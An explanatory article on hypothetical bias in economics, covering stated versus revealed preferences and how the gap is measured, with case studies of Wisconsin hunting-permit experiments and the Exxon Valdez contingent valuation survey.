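# Hypothetical bias and the gap between what people say they would choose and what they do

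## Stated choices, real choices and how the gap between them is measured

Hypothetical bias is economists' term for the difference between people's answers to a hypothetical question and their choices in the same situation when those choices have real consequences. If a shopper tells an interviewer that she would pay $10 for a bag of fair trade coffee and then walks past the same bag at $10 in a shop, her answer shows hypothetical bias. Psychologists study the related intention-behaviour gap, in which people intend to exercise or give up smoking but don't do it. In most studies of spending, people say they would pay more than they actually do. In some fields, however, the difference is reversed. Its apparent size depends heavily on what the researcher chooses to count.

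Researchers ask hypothetical questions mainly because they often cannot observe the real choice. For example, there is no market for a clean coastline, and a product still being designed has no sales. A survey also lets the researcher vary one condition at a time, whereas several often change together in ordinary life. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, note that economists outside environmental valuation long considered hypothetical bias sufficient reason to reject such answers, but that this attitude is now changing.

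AI developers face the same problem. Their systems learn what people want from statements, ratings of the systems' output and recorded behaviour such as clicks and purchases, and these sources can conflict for the same person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of the human feedback that developers use to align AI systems, includes a comparison of participants' own scores for how much each feature influenced their decisions with the weights that a statistical method recovered from those decisions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' terms to language models themselves, comparing the principles in a model's answers to abstract prompts with its decisions in detailed scenarios.

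### Terms

A stated preference is one that a researcher infers from what a person says she wants or would choose. A revealed preference is one that the researcher infers from the choices the person actually makes. The researcher observes only an answer on a form or evidence of behaviour, such as a till receipt. Neither kind of preference is itself observable, as *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes at the outset. A receipt for one brand of coffee may mean that the buyer likes that brand, or that the shop had run out of the one she prefers.

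Much of the research concerns money. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to get something, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, note that willingness to accept is consistently larger than willingness to pay, and that hypothetical bias may be part of the reason. There is less evidence on sellers than on buyers. Morone and Tiranzoni, in *From Hypothetical to Real*, compared sellers' stated and actual values in the television series *Pawn Stars* and found that sellers persistently overstated their values, though by less for items they had bought or come across than for personal possessions. Some of that gap is probably bargaining, since sellers in a pawn shop have good reason to ask for more than they would accept.

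Two survey formats come up repeatedly below. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a scheme and ask people what they would pay under it for something that has no market price. In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly among options that differ in several attributes, usually including price.

Definitions of hypothetical bias vary. Haghani and colleagues collected about thirty, several of which define it as overstatement, and argued for a definition that leaves the direction open. Laboratory experiments on unexpected waiting, which they review, support this choice. The hypothetical and real versions of these experiments differed only in their consequences. In the hypothetical version, people understated what they would pay to avoid the wait, valuing the time at 70 percent of its value in the real version.

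The usual summary figure is the calibration factor, the average hypothetical value divided by the average real value. A factor of 2 means that people on average stated twice what they paid. The waiting experiments have a factor of 0.7. Some authors invert the ratio. List and Shogren, in *Calibration of the difference between actual and hypothetical valuations*, report factors of 0.3 and 0.4 for auction bids and describe 0.3 as the more severe, which makes sense only if they divided the real value by the hypothetical one. Under the definition used here, their factors are about 3.3 and 2.5.

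### Three measurements of one gap

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people whether they would buy a coffee grinder at $10, and later offers the same people the grinder at that price. Sixty say they would buy it, and forty buy it.

| | Bought | Did not buy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Said no | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The ratio of the two totals is 60/40, or 1.5. This is a ratio of shares of people. Strictly, a calibration factor is calculated from sums of money, but the logic is the same. A shopkeeper who only has to decide how many grinders to order can divide the survey figure by 1.5.

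Someone who wants to predict what a particular person will do needs the share of people whose answer matched their action, which is 70 percent here. Of the other 30 people, 25 said yes and didn't buy, and 5 said no and bought. The totals show only the net difference of 20. Dividing the stated total by 1.5 corrects the sales forecast but none of the 30 individual errors. If 15 people had erred in each direction, the totals would have matched, giving a ratio of 1, but 30 people would still have been misclassified.

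The remaining measurement is of how choices change. Suppose the price drops to $8, and now 70 people say they would buy and 50 do. The ratio falls to 1.4, but the survey correctly predicted that the price cut would add ten buyers. If instead 70 people say they would buy and only 42 do, the survey predicted ten more buyers and the shop gained two. You can't tell from the figures at $10 which of these will happen.

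A treatment effect is the change in an outcome that a researcher causes, for example by cutting a price or adding a label. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, uses the example of a sustainability label on food. To find out how much the label adds to willingness to pay, a researcher has to compare the label's effect under hypothetical stakes with its effect under real stakes. The difference between these effects has no general relation to the gap between hypothetical and real average willingness to pay for the unlabelled product. In data from existing experiments, Fitzgerald found cases where the two had opposite signs.

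A field study in Thailand allows all three measurements on the same people. Ryan, Mentzakis and colleagues, in *External Validity of Contingent Valuation*, asked parents and guardians of kindergarten children whether they would buy a six-month prepaid dental plan at one of four randomly assigned prices. About a week and a half later, they received a real offer at the same price, and health workers came to collect the money within two days. The table gives the results for the 135 people who completed both rounds.

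| Price (baht) | People | Said yes | Bought | Ratio | Answer and act differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36 | 20 | 12 | 1.7 | 10 (28%) |
| 250 | 33 | 16 | 7 | 2.3 | 9 (27%) |
| 300 | 35 | 15 | 4 | 3.8 | 11 (31%) |
| 400 | 31 | 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 8 (26%) |
| All | 135 | 61 | 25 | 2.4 | 38 (28%) |

The ratio triples between the lowest price and the highest because its denominator, the number of buyers, shrinks. The share of people who acted against their answer hardly changes. Unlike in the invented example, nearly all the errors run one way: 37 people said yes and did not buy, and one said no and bought. Between 200 and 400 baht, the share saying yes fell by about 23 percentage points and the share buying fell by about 27. With only thirty-odd people in each group, the difference between those two declines could be due to chance. An official using this survey would therefore have overestimated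 total enrolment by a factor of more than two, but would have come fairly close in predicting the number of customers lost to a price rise.

Haghani and colleagues report that in many choice experiments, people overstate how likely they are to buy a product, and hence their total willingness to pay. But the extra amount they say they would pay for a better version is often about right.

The reverse also occurs. Méango and colleagues used a large American survey of older people, which in 2016 asked some working respondents aged 50 to 65 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good and if it was poor. For good health, the stated chance of being out of work averaged 14.3 percent, and the estimate from actual behaviour was 15.2 percent. A researcher who compared only these figures would have found almost no bias. For poor health, the figures were 38.5 and 31.0 percent.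 Respondents therefore overstated the effect of poor health by about half, putting it at 24.2 percentage points when the behavioural estimate was 15.8.

The behavioural estimate may overstate the effect of illness, because people who fell ill by 2018 were already more often out of work in 2016 (15 percent, against 7 percent of the others). To address this, Méango and colleagues compared people who had given similar stated chances, using those answers as an indication of their underlying attachment to work. The estimated effect then fell slightly, to 13.8 points, so the stated effect looks even more exaggerated, provided that the answers capture the relevant differences between people.

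### The same people, or two groups

Ryan and colleagues used a within-person design, in which the same people answer the hypothetical question and face the real choice. In a between-group design, the researcher instead divides people at random, asks one group the hypothetical question and gives the other the real choice.

Only the within-person design can fill in the inner cells of the grinder table. With two separate groups of 100, the researcher would learn only that 60 said yes in one and 40 bought in the other. If *b* people would say yes and not buy, and *c* would say no and buy, these totals imply only that *b* − *c* = 20. The number of people misclassified is *b* + *c* = 20 + 2*c*, and since *c* can be anything from 0 to 40, that number could be as low as 20 or as high as 100. Two groups are also too few to measure a difference in treatment effects. For the food label, a researcher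 needs four groups, with and without the label under both hypothetical and real stakes. Fitzgerald points out that most traditional tests of hypothetical bias have had only two.

In a within-person design, answering the hypothetical question may change what the person later does. Someone who has told a health worker that she would buy the plan may feel bound to buy it, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. There is some evidence that this happens. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, found less bias in within-group comparisons across 28 studies, and suggested that participants may try to keep their real values consistent with their hypothetical ones. Haghani and colleagues found that health research, where most tests show a negligible gap, has used only within-person comparisons, which may partly explain that result.

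Ryan and colleagues tested whether the hypothetical question influenced the later choice by making the real offer to a separate group who had never seen the question. In that group, 22 of 122 people (18.0 percent) bought the plan, compared with 18.5 percent of those asked beforehand. In this case, at least, the earlier question seems to have made no difference. Dropout was another problem with the design. Of the 240 people who were to answer both rounds, 105 dropped out, and the people who stay in a study may be more consistent than those who leave. A respondent's circumstances can also change between the answer and the real choice. This matters little over a week and a half, but over two years the changes can be large enough to make an accurate answer look biased.

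### Why the real choice is only a benchmark

Calling the gap a bias assumes that the real choice is the correct one. Murphy and colleagues make this assumption openly, treating actual cash payments as unbiased measures of true willingness to pay. But "real" choices are made in a wide range of situations. In most of the comparisons that Haghani and colleagues reviewed (39), the benchmark was itself a laboratory task, typically one in which participants knew that a randomly drawn choice would be binding. Only seven used records of everyday choices that no researcher had influenced. Even a real donation in a laboratory may make the donor look more generous than they are, because they know they are being watched.

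Choices outside the laboratory also depend on what the shop stocks, what it charges and, often, what people bought last week. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They list conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, inexperience, marketing, and costs and benefits that fall at different times. Their clearest evidence comes from four American companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. Six months after being hired, between 25 and 43 percent of employees had joined when they had to sign up, compared with between 86 and 96 percent when the company enrolled them unless they objected. If 70 percent of new employees had told a survey that they wanted to join, the same answers would have overstated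 their wish to save when measured against enrollment under the old default and understated it when measured against enrollment under the new one.

Self-control problems also make the benchmark doubtful. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an act takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives future effort and benefits half the weight of immediate ones. Well in advance, she values the act at −2 + 3 = 1 and intends to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full, so the value falls to −4 + 3 = −1 and she puts it off. A survey taken in advance would record her honest intention, which differs from her real choice. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

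How much this matters depends on the purpose. Real choices are the right standard for forecasting sales or enrolment, because they are what is being forecast. Beshears and colleagues would use both self-reports and behaviour as evidence of what people want or what would be good for them, without taking either at face value. They cite American smokers, 70 percent of whom said they wanted to quit. In the previous year, 41 percent had stopped for at least a day and then resumed, and it would be odd to treat their later smoking as complete evidence of what they preferred.

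## Goose hunting permits in Wisconsin: real cheques against survey answers

Early tests of survey valuation grew out of a worry that people would answer strategically. A public good, such as a road or a broadcast, benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it. People therefore have a reason to understate what it is worth to them if they must pay the sum they name, and to overstate it if they pay nothing. Bohm (1972), in *Estimating the demand for public goods*, set out to measure how far people act on these incentives.

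In 1969, 211 randomly chosen Stockholm residents came to the Swedish broadcasting company and wrote down the most they would pay to watch a new comedy programme. They would see it only if their stated amounts together covered the cost. Bohm split them into five groups with different rules for what they would pay if it was shown. People in the first group would pay the amount they had stated, and those in the second a fixed percentage of it, so both groups had a reason to understate. A lottery would decide the third group's payment rule. People in the fourth would pay 5 kronor each, about the price of a cinema ticket, and those in the fifth would pay nothing, so most people in these two groups had a reason to overstate.

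The average answers did not differ significantly between the groups tempted to understate and those tempted to overstate, and Bohm concluded that the feared misrepresentation "may have been exaggerated". Another group answered a purely hypothetical question. Bohm and Dufwenberg (2003) report in *Politik på prov* that its average was significantly higher than that of the groups whose answers had consequences.

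Both results call for some caution. Bohm had explained to participants why they might be tempted to answer dishonestly, urged them to be honest as a kind of duty, and told them that their answers would be made public. Bohm and Dufwenberg acknowledge that these appeals may have cancelled out the incentives to misstate. The hypothetical group was only asked what the programme was worth, so it differed from the others in its instructions as well as its stakes. In 1982 Bohm ran a similar comparison with Swedish municipalities, which were offered a set of building statistics. Those with a reason not to overstate gave an average value of 827 kronor, compared with 889 for those with a reason not to understate.

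### Three samples of goose hunters

Richard Bishop, an economist, and Thomas Heberlein, a rural sociologist, doubted that answers to hypothetical survey questions would match behaviour, partly because of a 1930s study by Richard LaPiere. He found that hotels and restaurants that had served Chinese guests said by letter that they would not. Their paper, *Measuring Values of Extramarket Goods* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1979), tested this with permits to hunt in Wisconsin's Horicon Zone, an area of marsh and farmland where Canada geese gather each autumn. The state had issued nearly 14,000 free permits, each allowing its holder to take one goose between 1 and 15 October 1978.

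Bishop and Heberlein drew three random samples of permit holders. They sent 237 hunters a cheque for between $1 and $200, with instructions to return either the cheque or the permit. Another 353 received a questionnaire that made the same offer in almost the same words but stressed that the sale was imaginary. It also asked whether they would buy a permit at a given price if they had none. After the season, the remaining 300 answered questions that allowed the researchers to estimate a value from travel costs.

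The cheque is a good test because it is incentive compatible, meaning that a truthful answer serves the respondent best. A hunter who would give up the permit for $40 is better off keeping a $50 cheque and returning a $30 one, because she cannot raise the offer by pretending to want more.

| Method | Value per permit | Value of all permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real cash offers to sell | $63 | $880,000 |
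| Hypothetical willingness to sell | $101 | $1,411,000 |
| Hypothetical willingness to pay | $21 | $293,000 |
| Travel cost, time valued at zero | $11 | $159,000 |
| Travel cost, time at a quarter of median income | $28 | $387,000 |
| Travel cost, time at half of median income | $45 | $636,000 |

Hunters asked to imagine selling their permits wanted 1.6 times the value estimated from real cheque offers, while hunters asked to imagine buying a permit offered a third of that value. Bishop and Heberlein concluded that hypothetical willingness to pay should count as a lower bound on a permit's value and hypothetical willingness to sell as an upper bound.

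### From yes or no to an average

Each hunter who received a cheque revealed only whether the lowest sum they would accept was above or below the amount on it. But because the amounts were random, the share of hunters who refused $50 estimates the share whose minimum was above $50, and the same is true for every other amount.

The average minimum follows from these shares. A hunter with a minimum of $40 would refuse every whole-dollar offer up to $39, so the number of offers a hunter would refuse is about the same as their minimum in dollars. Adding up the share of refusals at $1, $2, $3 and so on therefore gives approximately the average minimum, which is the area under the curve on a graph of the share of refusals against the amount offered.

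Bishop and Heberlein fitted such curves with a logit model, a standard formula for the probability of a yes-or-no choice. They published the coefficients in a chapter of *Valuing Environmental Goods* by Cummings, Brookshire and Schulze. The curves imply the following refusals.

| Offer | Refused real cash | Refused hypothetical cash |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 78% | 82% |
| $50 | 35% | 59% |
| $100 | 19% | 46% |
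| $200 | 9% | 34% |

At $10 the two groups hardly differ. The gap opens as the offer rises, because a larger sum persuaded far more people when it was real. The averages also depend on where the calculation stops. Bishop and Heberlein cut both curves off at $200, the largest amount they had offered, though a third of the hypothetical group would still have been refusing. The medians, at which half of the hunters would sell, don't depend on this cut-off. They were $29 for real cash and $80 for hypothetical cash, a ratio of 2.8. (The published coefficients reproduce the $101 average, but for real cash they give about $56, not $63.)

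Some hunters turned down hypothetical money that they would have taken in reality. Bishop and Heberlein also asked the hunters how committed they were to goose hunting. Commitment predicted refusals about twice as strongly in the hypothetical group as in the group offered real cash, and the size of the offer mattered less. The researchers suggested that the hunters had never put a price on a goose hunt, so those without a real cheque in front of them answered from their general feeling about hunting, while a real cheque gave the others a reason to think about the money.

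### A dispute over who counts

Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell reanalysed the goose data and found no statistically significant gap between real and hypothetical sales after removing hunters they thought were not taking part seriously. They removed 15 people in the cash group who had neither cashed the cheque nor sent it back. They also removed people who had refused $75 or more in the cash group, or $50 or more in the hypothetical group, because they thought these offers were too generous to refuse except in protest. Cummings and colleagues accepted their result in their own part of the volume.

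Bishop and Heberlein disputed the idea that the 15 hunters had refused to make a point. They argued that the hunters had probably just torn up the cheque, which was the easiest way to refuse. They also thought it implausible that people would give up $75 to $200 of real money as a protest, and hunters' attitudes to valuation research did not predict who refused.

The second step removed a tenth of the cash group but more than half of the hypothetical group, which supports Bishop and Heberlein. Dropping people because they refused lowers the estimated selling price, so dropping far more of them from the group with the higher price narrows the gap almost automatically. Carson and Mitchell may still have been right that some hypothetical refusals were protests. But a protest costs nothing on a questionnaire and up to $200 with a cheque in hand, and hypothetical bias includes responses that disappear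 when they cost money.

The cash offers were also an imperfect standard. Bishop and Heberlein called them a simulated market because each hunter had only one chance to sell and no experience of prices. Some hunters might have refused a good offer to push up the study's estimate of what hunting is worth.

### What the journeys showed

The travel-cost method uses revealed preferences, inferring the value of a place from what people spend to reach it. Hunters who live far from Horicon pay more to get there than those who live nearby, and fewer of them go. The researcher treats the extra cost as an entrance fee, estimates how many hunters would come at each fee, and calculates how much more the hunters would have paid than they did.

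The travel-cost estimate was still well below the cash value, and it depended on the value of hunters' travel time, which could not be determined from the data. Valuing the time at nothing gave $11 per permit, and valuing it at half the median income rate gave $45. The only guidance on which value to use came from studies of urban transport. Bishop and Heberlein later revised their model and preferred a figure of $32, again with time at half the income rate.

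Bishop and Heberlein list other weaknesses of the travel cost method. Drivers may not notice costs such as tyre wear, and may not treat money spent on the road like a fee paid at a gate. A trip can also have several purposes. Researchers had often used travel costs to check survey values, and in a later paper with two co-authors, Bishop and Heberlein remarked that this could be "like the blind leading the blind".

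### Selling is not buying

The overstatement by sellers comes from a clean comparison, because the real and hypothetical groups answered the same question. The apparent understatement by buyers comes from comparing the $21 people said they would *pay* with the $63 for which people really *sold*, so both the stakes and the question differ. Bishop and Heberlein never sold a goose permit for real money, so they had no real purchase price to compare with the $21.

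They still had a reason to compare the two figures. In standard theory, willingness to accept and willingness to pay for a minor item should differ only through an income effect. Owning the permit makes the seller slightly richer than the buyer, and richer people may value hunting more. In the goose data, income barely affected the answers, so real buyers should also have paid about $63, and $21 was too low. The revised travel-cost value of $32, which estimates what hunters would pay, also suggested that $21 was too low.

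But the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay is usually larger than income can explain. Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, found that the ratio of the first to the second was not significantly different in real and hypothetical experiments. Among the goose hunters, the hypothetical ratio was $101 to $21, or 4.8. If it had been the same with real money, real willingness to pay would have been about $13. By this rough calculation, the hypothetical $21 would have been an overstatement by a factor of 1.6, not the understatement it appeared to be.

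### Deer permits at Sandhill

The missing measurement came in 1983, when Bishop, Heberlein and colleagues studied a one-day deer hunt at Sandhill, a fenced wildlife research area in Wisconsin known for its trophy bucks (*Does Contingent Valuation Work?*, 1984). More than 5,000 people had applied for 150 free permits, which the state allocated by lottery. The researchers could buy four permits from winners and sell four to losers, so they held auctions. Half of the winners made real offers to sell and half made hypothetical ones. Six hundred of the losers made real or hypothetical bids to buy, under four different sets of rules.

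| Auction | Real mean | Hypothetical mean | Hypothetical ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying: sealed bid | $24 | $32 | 1.3 |
| Buying: own first bid, then telephone bidding | $19 | $43 | 2.3 |
| Buying: random first price, then telephone bidding | $24 | $43 | 1.8 |
| Buying: sealed bid, winners pay the fifth-highest bid | $25 | $42 | 1.7 |
| Selling: sealed bid | $1,184 | $833 | 0.7 |

Buyers overstated what they would pay under all four sets of rules, and the difference was statistically significant in all but the first. Across the four, hypothetical amounts averaged $40 and real amounts averaged $23. This contradicted what Bishop and colleagues had expected from the goose study, but it fits the rough calculation above.

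Hypothetical bids also changed more easily than real ones. In the second auction, hunters bid by post and could then change their bids by telephone. Real bids rose from $14 to $19 on average, and hypothetical bids from $25 to $43. In the third auction, the researchers chose the opening price at random, and each extra dollar in it added about 15 cents to the final hypothetical bid but had no detectable effect on the real one.

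The selling results are harder to interpret. A few people asked for as much as $20,000, even after the researchers had excluded a real bid of $1 million. With only 70 usable bids in each group, the difference between the means of $1,184 and $833 could easily be chance. The medians were further apart, at $550 for real offers and $102 for hypothetical ones. If anything, sellers at Sandhill understated their price when the sale was hypothetical, whereas the goose hunters had overstated theirs.

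Bishop and colleagues suspected that the auctions had distorted the deer hunters' bids. Deer hunters had to guess what others would bid, whereas goose hunters were offered a cheque for a known amount. A lottery winner could ask a very high price for her permit at little risk, because she could still go hunting if it didn't sell. Buyers had a reason to bid low, since a hunter who values a permit at $40 gains nothing by winning it with a bid of $40 but comes out $10 ahead if she wins it with $30. Hunters would have less reason to bid this way when no permit was at stake. The auctions would therefore push real selling prices up and real buying prices down, making hypothetical buyers' bids look more inflated than they were.

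The fourth buying auction was meant to remove this incentive. Winners paid the highest losing bid, so a hunter's own bid determined whether she bought a permit but not what she paid, and her best strategy was to bid its full value to her. Real bids still averaged $25, about the same as in the ordinary sealed auction. The hunters may have been cautious for some other reason, as Bishop and colleagues thought, or may not have understood the unfamiliar rule. Or $25 may have been close to what a permit was worth to them, in which case the survey answers did overstate its value.

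The auctions showed that the gap between buying and selling prices is not a product of hypothetical questions. With real money and real permits, the average seller asked about fifty times what the average buyer offered. Strategic bidding probably explains some of the gap, and experience may reduce it. Bishop and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment at the University of Wyoming in which people bid either to avoid drinking a foul-tasting liquid or to be paid for drinking it. Sellers at first demanded much more than buyers would pay, in both hypothetical and real rounds, but after several real rounds their price fell to roughly the buyers' level. Hunters who lose a season get no such practice, and Bishop and Heberlein argued that the high price hunters first ask may be the right measure of that loss.

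Bishop and colleagues thought an error of the size they had found among buyers was tolerable for deer management, because Wisconsin would probably make much the same decisions whether a permit was valued at $40 or $23. The state could hardly do so with values of $23 and $1,184, both of which came from real bids.

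## The Exxon Valdez survey and the use of stated values in law

Researchers in Wisconsin could check hunters' answers by offering real money for real permits, but they have no such check when oil pollutes a coast that most of the people who care about it have never visited. Economists call the value people place on a place or species they don't use "passive use value", or "existence value" in older work. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* that officials seeking damages for harm to nature should be able to claim for lost passive use value if they could calculate it reliably.

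Other losses from a spill can be observed. Fishermen land fewer fish, which have a market price, motels lose bookings, and boaters drive further to find clean water. But a woman in Ohio who is distressed by the death of sea otters in Alaska still buys the same groceries and takes the same holidays. She might donate to a conservation charity, but a protected coast is a public good, so her donation is a poor measure of what the coast is worth to her. A survey is the only way to put a figure on such losses, because passive use "leaves no behavioral trace", a saying among economists that Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) cite in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

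Leaving out passive-use value makes a large difference. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989, one group of economists valued the lost recreational visits at $3.8 million. Randall (1993), in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation*, pointed out that a polluter can also avoid restoration costs that are "grossly disproportionate" to the value of what is restored. If that value were only $3.8 million, almost any serious restoration would fail the test.

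### From an interview to $2.8 billion

Alaska, which was suing Exxon, commissioned a contingent valuation survey from a team led by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, who had earlier disputed the goose permit results. *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992) describes the team's 18 months of focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys. From January 1991, interviewers questioned 1,043 people in randomly chosen homes across the country, with a response rate of 75 percent. By chance the sample included no Alaskan households, so few respondents were likely to have used the Sound.

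The interviewer spent almost half of the 40-minute interview presenting the scenario, using maps and photographs to describe the Sound, the spill and its effects. Searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, and scientists estimated that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000. The interviewer said that no species faced extinction and that bird populations would recover within three to five years, but that another such spill was almost certain within ten years unless the government acted. Under the proposed plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, preventing accidents and containing any oil that escaped.

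The interviewer then described the payment vehicle, or how the plan would be paid for. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household would pay a one-time federal tax. The team had also tested higher oil prices, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had made petrol prices too unstable. Before asking for a vote, the interviewer read out reasons why some people voted against the plan, such as needing the money for other things.

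The respondent then said whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a specific amount, which Carson and Mitchell's team had assigned at random. The team chose a vote because a single yes-or-no question of this kind can be incentive compatible. They then asked a follow-up question with a higher price for those who had voted for the plan and a lower price for everyone else.

| First price | Voted for | Next price if for | Next price if against or unsure |
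|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | $30 | $5 |
| $30 | 52% | $60 | $10 |
| $60 | 51% | $120 | $30 |
| $120 | 34% | $250 | $60 |

Each pair of answers places a household's willingness to pay within a range. Someone who voted for the plan at $30 and against it at $60 would pay something in between. Combining all the ranges, Carson and colleagues estimated that 71 percent of households would pay more than $5, 54 percent more than $30, 38 percent more than $60 and 9 percent more than $250. The median is therefore between $30 and $60. A smooth curve fitted to the same answers put it at $31 in the original report, and the national figure follows from one multiplication:

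$31 × 90,838,000 English-speaking households = $2.8 billion

The follow-up question made the estimate more precise but probably lowered it. Someone who accepts $30 and is then asked about $60 may suspect that the government would waste the difference. Carson and colleagues got a median of about $41 using the first answers alone.

The survey team called $2.8 billion a lower bound for several reasons. The public owned the undamaged coast, so the correct measure was the compensation people would accept for its loss. But respondents find such questions implausible, so the team asked about willingness to pay, which is normally lower. The team also counted "not sure" as a vote against, showed no pictures of oiled birds, and used cautious estimates of the damage. It kept in the sample the 18 percent of respondents who objected, unprompted, that the oil companies should pay. Adjusting for those objections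 would have raised median willingness to pay to $38.

Using the median rather than the mean affected the estimate most. The median is the tax at which the plan would win half the votes, but the total that households would pay depends on the mean. Counting every household at the bottom of its range, so that one in the $30 to $60 range counts as $30, gives a mean of $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. A fitted curve that allows for households that would pay nothing gives a mean of $79.20 and a total of $7.19 billion. The mean is less stable than the median because it depends heavily on a few households. Of the $53.60, $22 comes from the 9 percent that would pay more than $250.

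These cautious choices all lower the estimate, but none measures hypothetical bias. If households would have paid only half of what their votes implied, the same calculation would have given $1.4 billion. The $2.8 billion figure is a lower bound only if any such overstatement raised the estimate by less than the cautious choices together lowered it, and the survey could not establish that.

### What Exxon paid, and when

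Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government, so no court ruled on the survey. Accounts of the sum differ. Randall gives $1.1 billion in compensation, on top of about $3 billion for the clean-up. Carson and colleagues give $1 billion in damages and restitution, and over $2 billion for response and restoration. *Contingent Valuation* (Carson, 2012) puts the settlement at "approximately $3 billion", but a footnote divides this into the same $1 billion and $2 billion. The compensation was therefore about $1 billion, and the $3 billion in *Contingent Valuation* includes the clean-up, which had begun in 1989.

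Randall and Carson disagree about the survey's influence. Randall writes that the parties negotiated the settlement before the valuation studies were complete, whereas Carson writes that Exxon saw the results and a settlement followed. Both accounts are consistent with the dates. Interviewing began in January 1991 and ended by about March, a federal court approved the settlement in October 1991, and the final report is dated 10 November 1992. Exxon could therefore have seen at most early results before it settled.

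Neither author offers evidence from the negotiations on whether those results changed what Exxon paid. The similarity between $2.8 billion and $3 billion is weak evidence that they did, because the first figure is the survey's estimate of damages and most of the second was spending on response and restoration. Exxon also faced other uncertainties. Carson notes that a trial would have had to settle whether maritime law limited the company's liability and how much of its clean-up spending counted towards the damages.

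### Answers that barely change with the damage

Exxon paid for research on contingent valuation, and economists presented the results at a conference in Washington in April 1992. The MIT economist Jerry Hausman edited the resulting book. The most damaging finding was that people's stated willingness to pay hardly changed with the quantity of the good, a problem called insensitivity to scope. In one study, researchers asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was as high for saving 2,000 birds as for saving 20,000 or 200,000.

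Critics inferred that respondents were naming a sum that felt right for a good cause rather than valuing birds, much as people give $20 to a charity without asking how many cases it will treat. If so, multiplying the answers by the number of households yields a large figure that has little to do with the damage.

Defenders objected to how the researchers ran the studies. The questionnaire had described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", so both may have sounded like small fractions. Randall added that the industry-funded researchers had used telephone and shopping-mall interviews, mostly asked people to name their own maximum, and kept extreme answers in the data. A few enormous sums can hide a real difference between groups. This criticism is fair, but noise is a less convincing explanation when a hundredfold difference in the number of birds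 had no visible effect.

The Alaska survey could not settle the argument because every respondent heard about the same spill. People who expected the next spill to be worse said they would pay more, which Carson and colleagues took as a sign of sensitivity to scope. But people who care more about wildlife may also expect worse damage, so that concern could explain the link.

In a randomised test in 1994, reported in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (1996), Carson, Hanemann and colleagues told one group of Californians that pollution was preventing two birds (bald eagles and peregrine falcons) and two fish from reproducing normally, and that recovery would take 50 years. They told another group only about the fish, which would recover in 15 years. In both cases, a clean-up programme would cut the recovery time to five years. At a tax of $10, 56 percent voted for the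 larger programme and 36 percent for the smaller one. At $215, the shares were 22 and 11 percent. Average willingness to pay, again counting each person at the bottom of their range, was $63.24 for the larger programme and $34.02 for the smaller.

These respondents clearly noticed what each programme offered. It is harder to judge whether they responded enough to the differences, because the programmes differed in kind as well as size. Adding eagles is different from adding more fish, and there is no theoretical basis for deciding how much extra the eagles should be worth.

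Hausman returned to the subject in 2012 and concluded that contingent valuation was hopeless. He cited overstated answers, the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and insensitivity to scope, which he thought the hardest to fix. He thought respondents largely invented their answers during the interview. He also thought it was too weak a test of scope to check only whether people's values for a large and a small programme differed by a statistically significant amount. He preferred an adding-up test, in which one group values cleaning lake A, a second values cleaning lake B after being told that A will be cleaned anyway, and a third values cleaning both. The first two values should add up to the third.

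Carson replied in the same journal issue that economic theory predicts many of the supposed failures. A household that has already paid for one environmental programme has less money left and more protected nature, so it should pay less for the next. This explains why a programme's value depends on its place in a sequence, but not why responses fail an adding-up test, because researchers already account for this effect by telling the second group about lake A.

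### The NOAA panel and the rule of dividing by two

The dispute reached the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for writing damage rules under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In 1992 NOAA appointed a six-member panel chaired by Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Solow and another member, the survey researcher Howard Schuman, had earlier advised the Alaska team.

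Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, accepted the critics' point that hypothetical markets tend to overstate willingness to pay, and found the bird result hard to reconcile with rational choice. They also doubted that the average household would actually pay even $5 to prevent each of the many possible spills and leaks, since the total could consume much of its income.

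The panel nonetheless concluded that a good survey could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". Such a survey should use a random sample, preferably interviewed face to face, and ask respondents to vote on whether to pay a stated amount. It should tell them about undamaged alternatives just before the vote, remind them that the money would come out of their other spending, and let them decline to answer. Researchers should choose the more cautious design when in doubt, and they bore the burden of proof. The panel would judge a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, respondents did not understand the task, or their answers varied too little with the scale of the damage.

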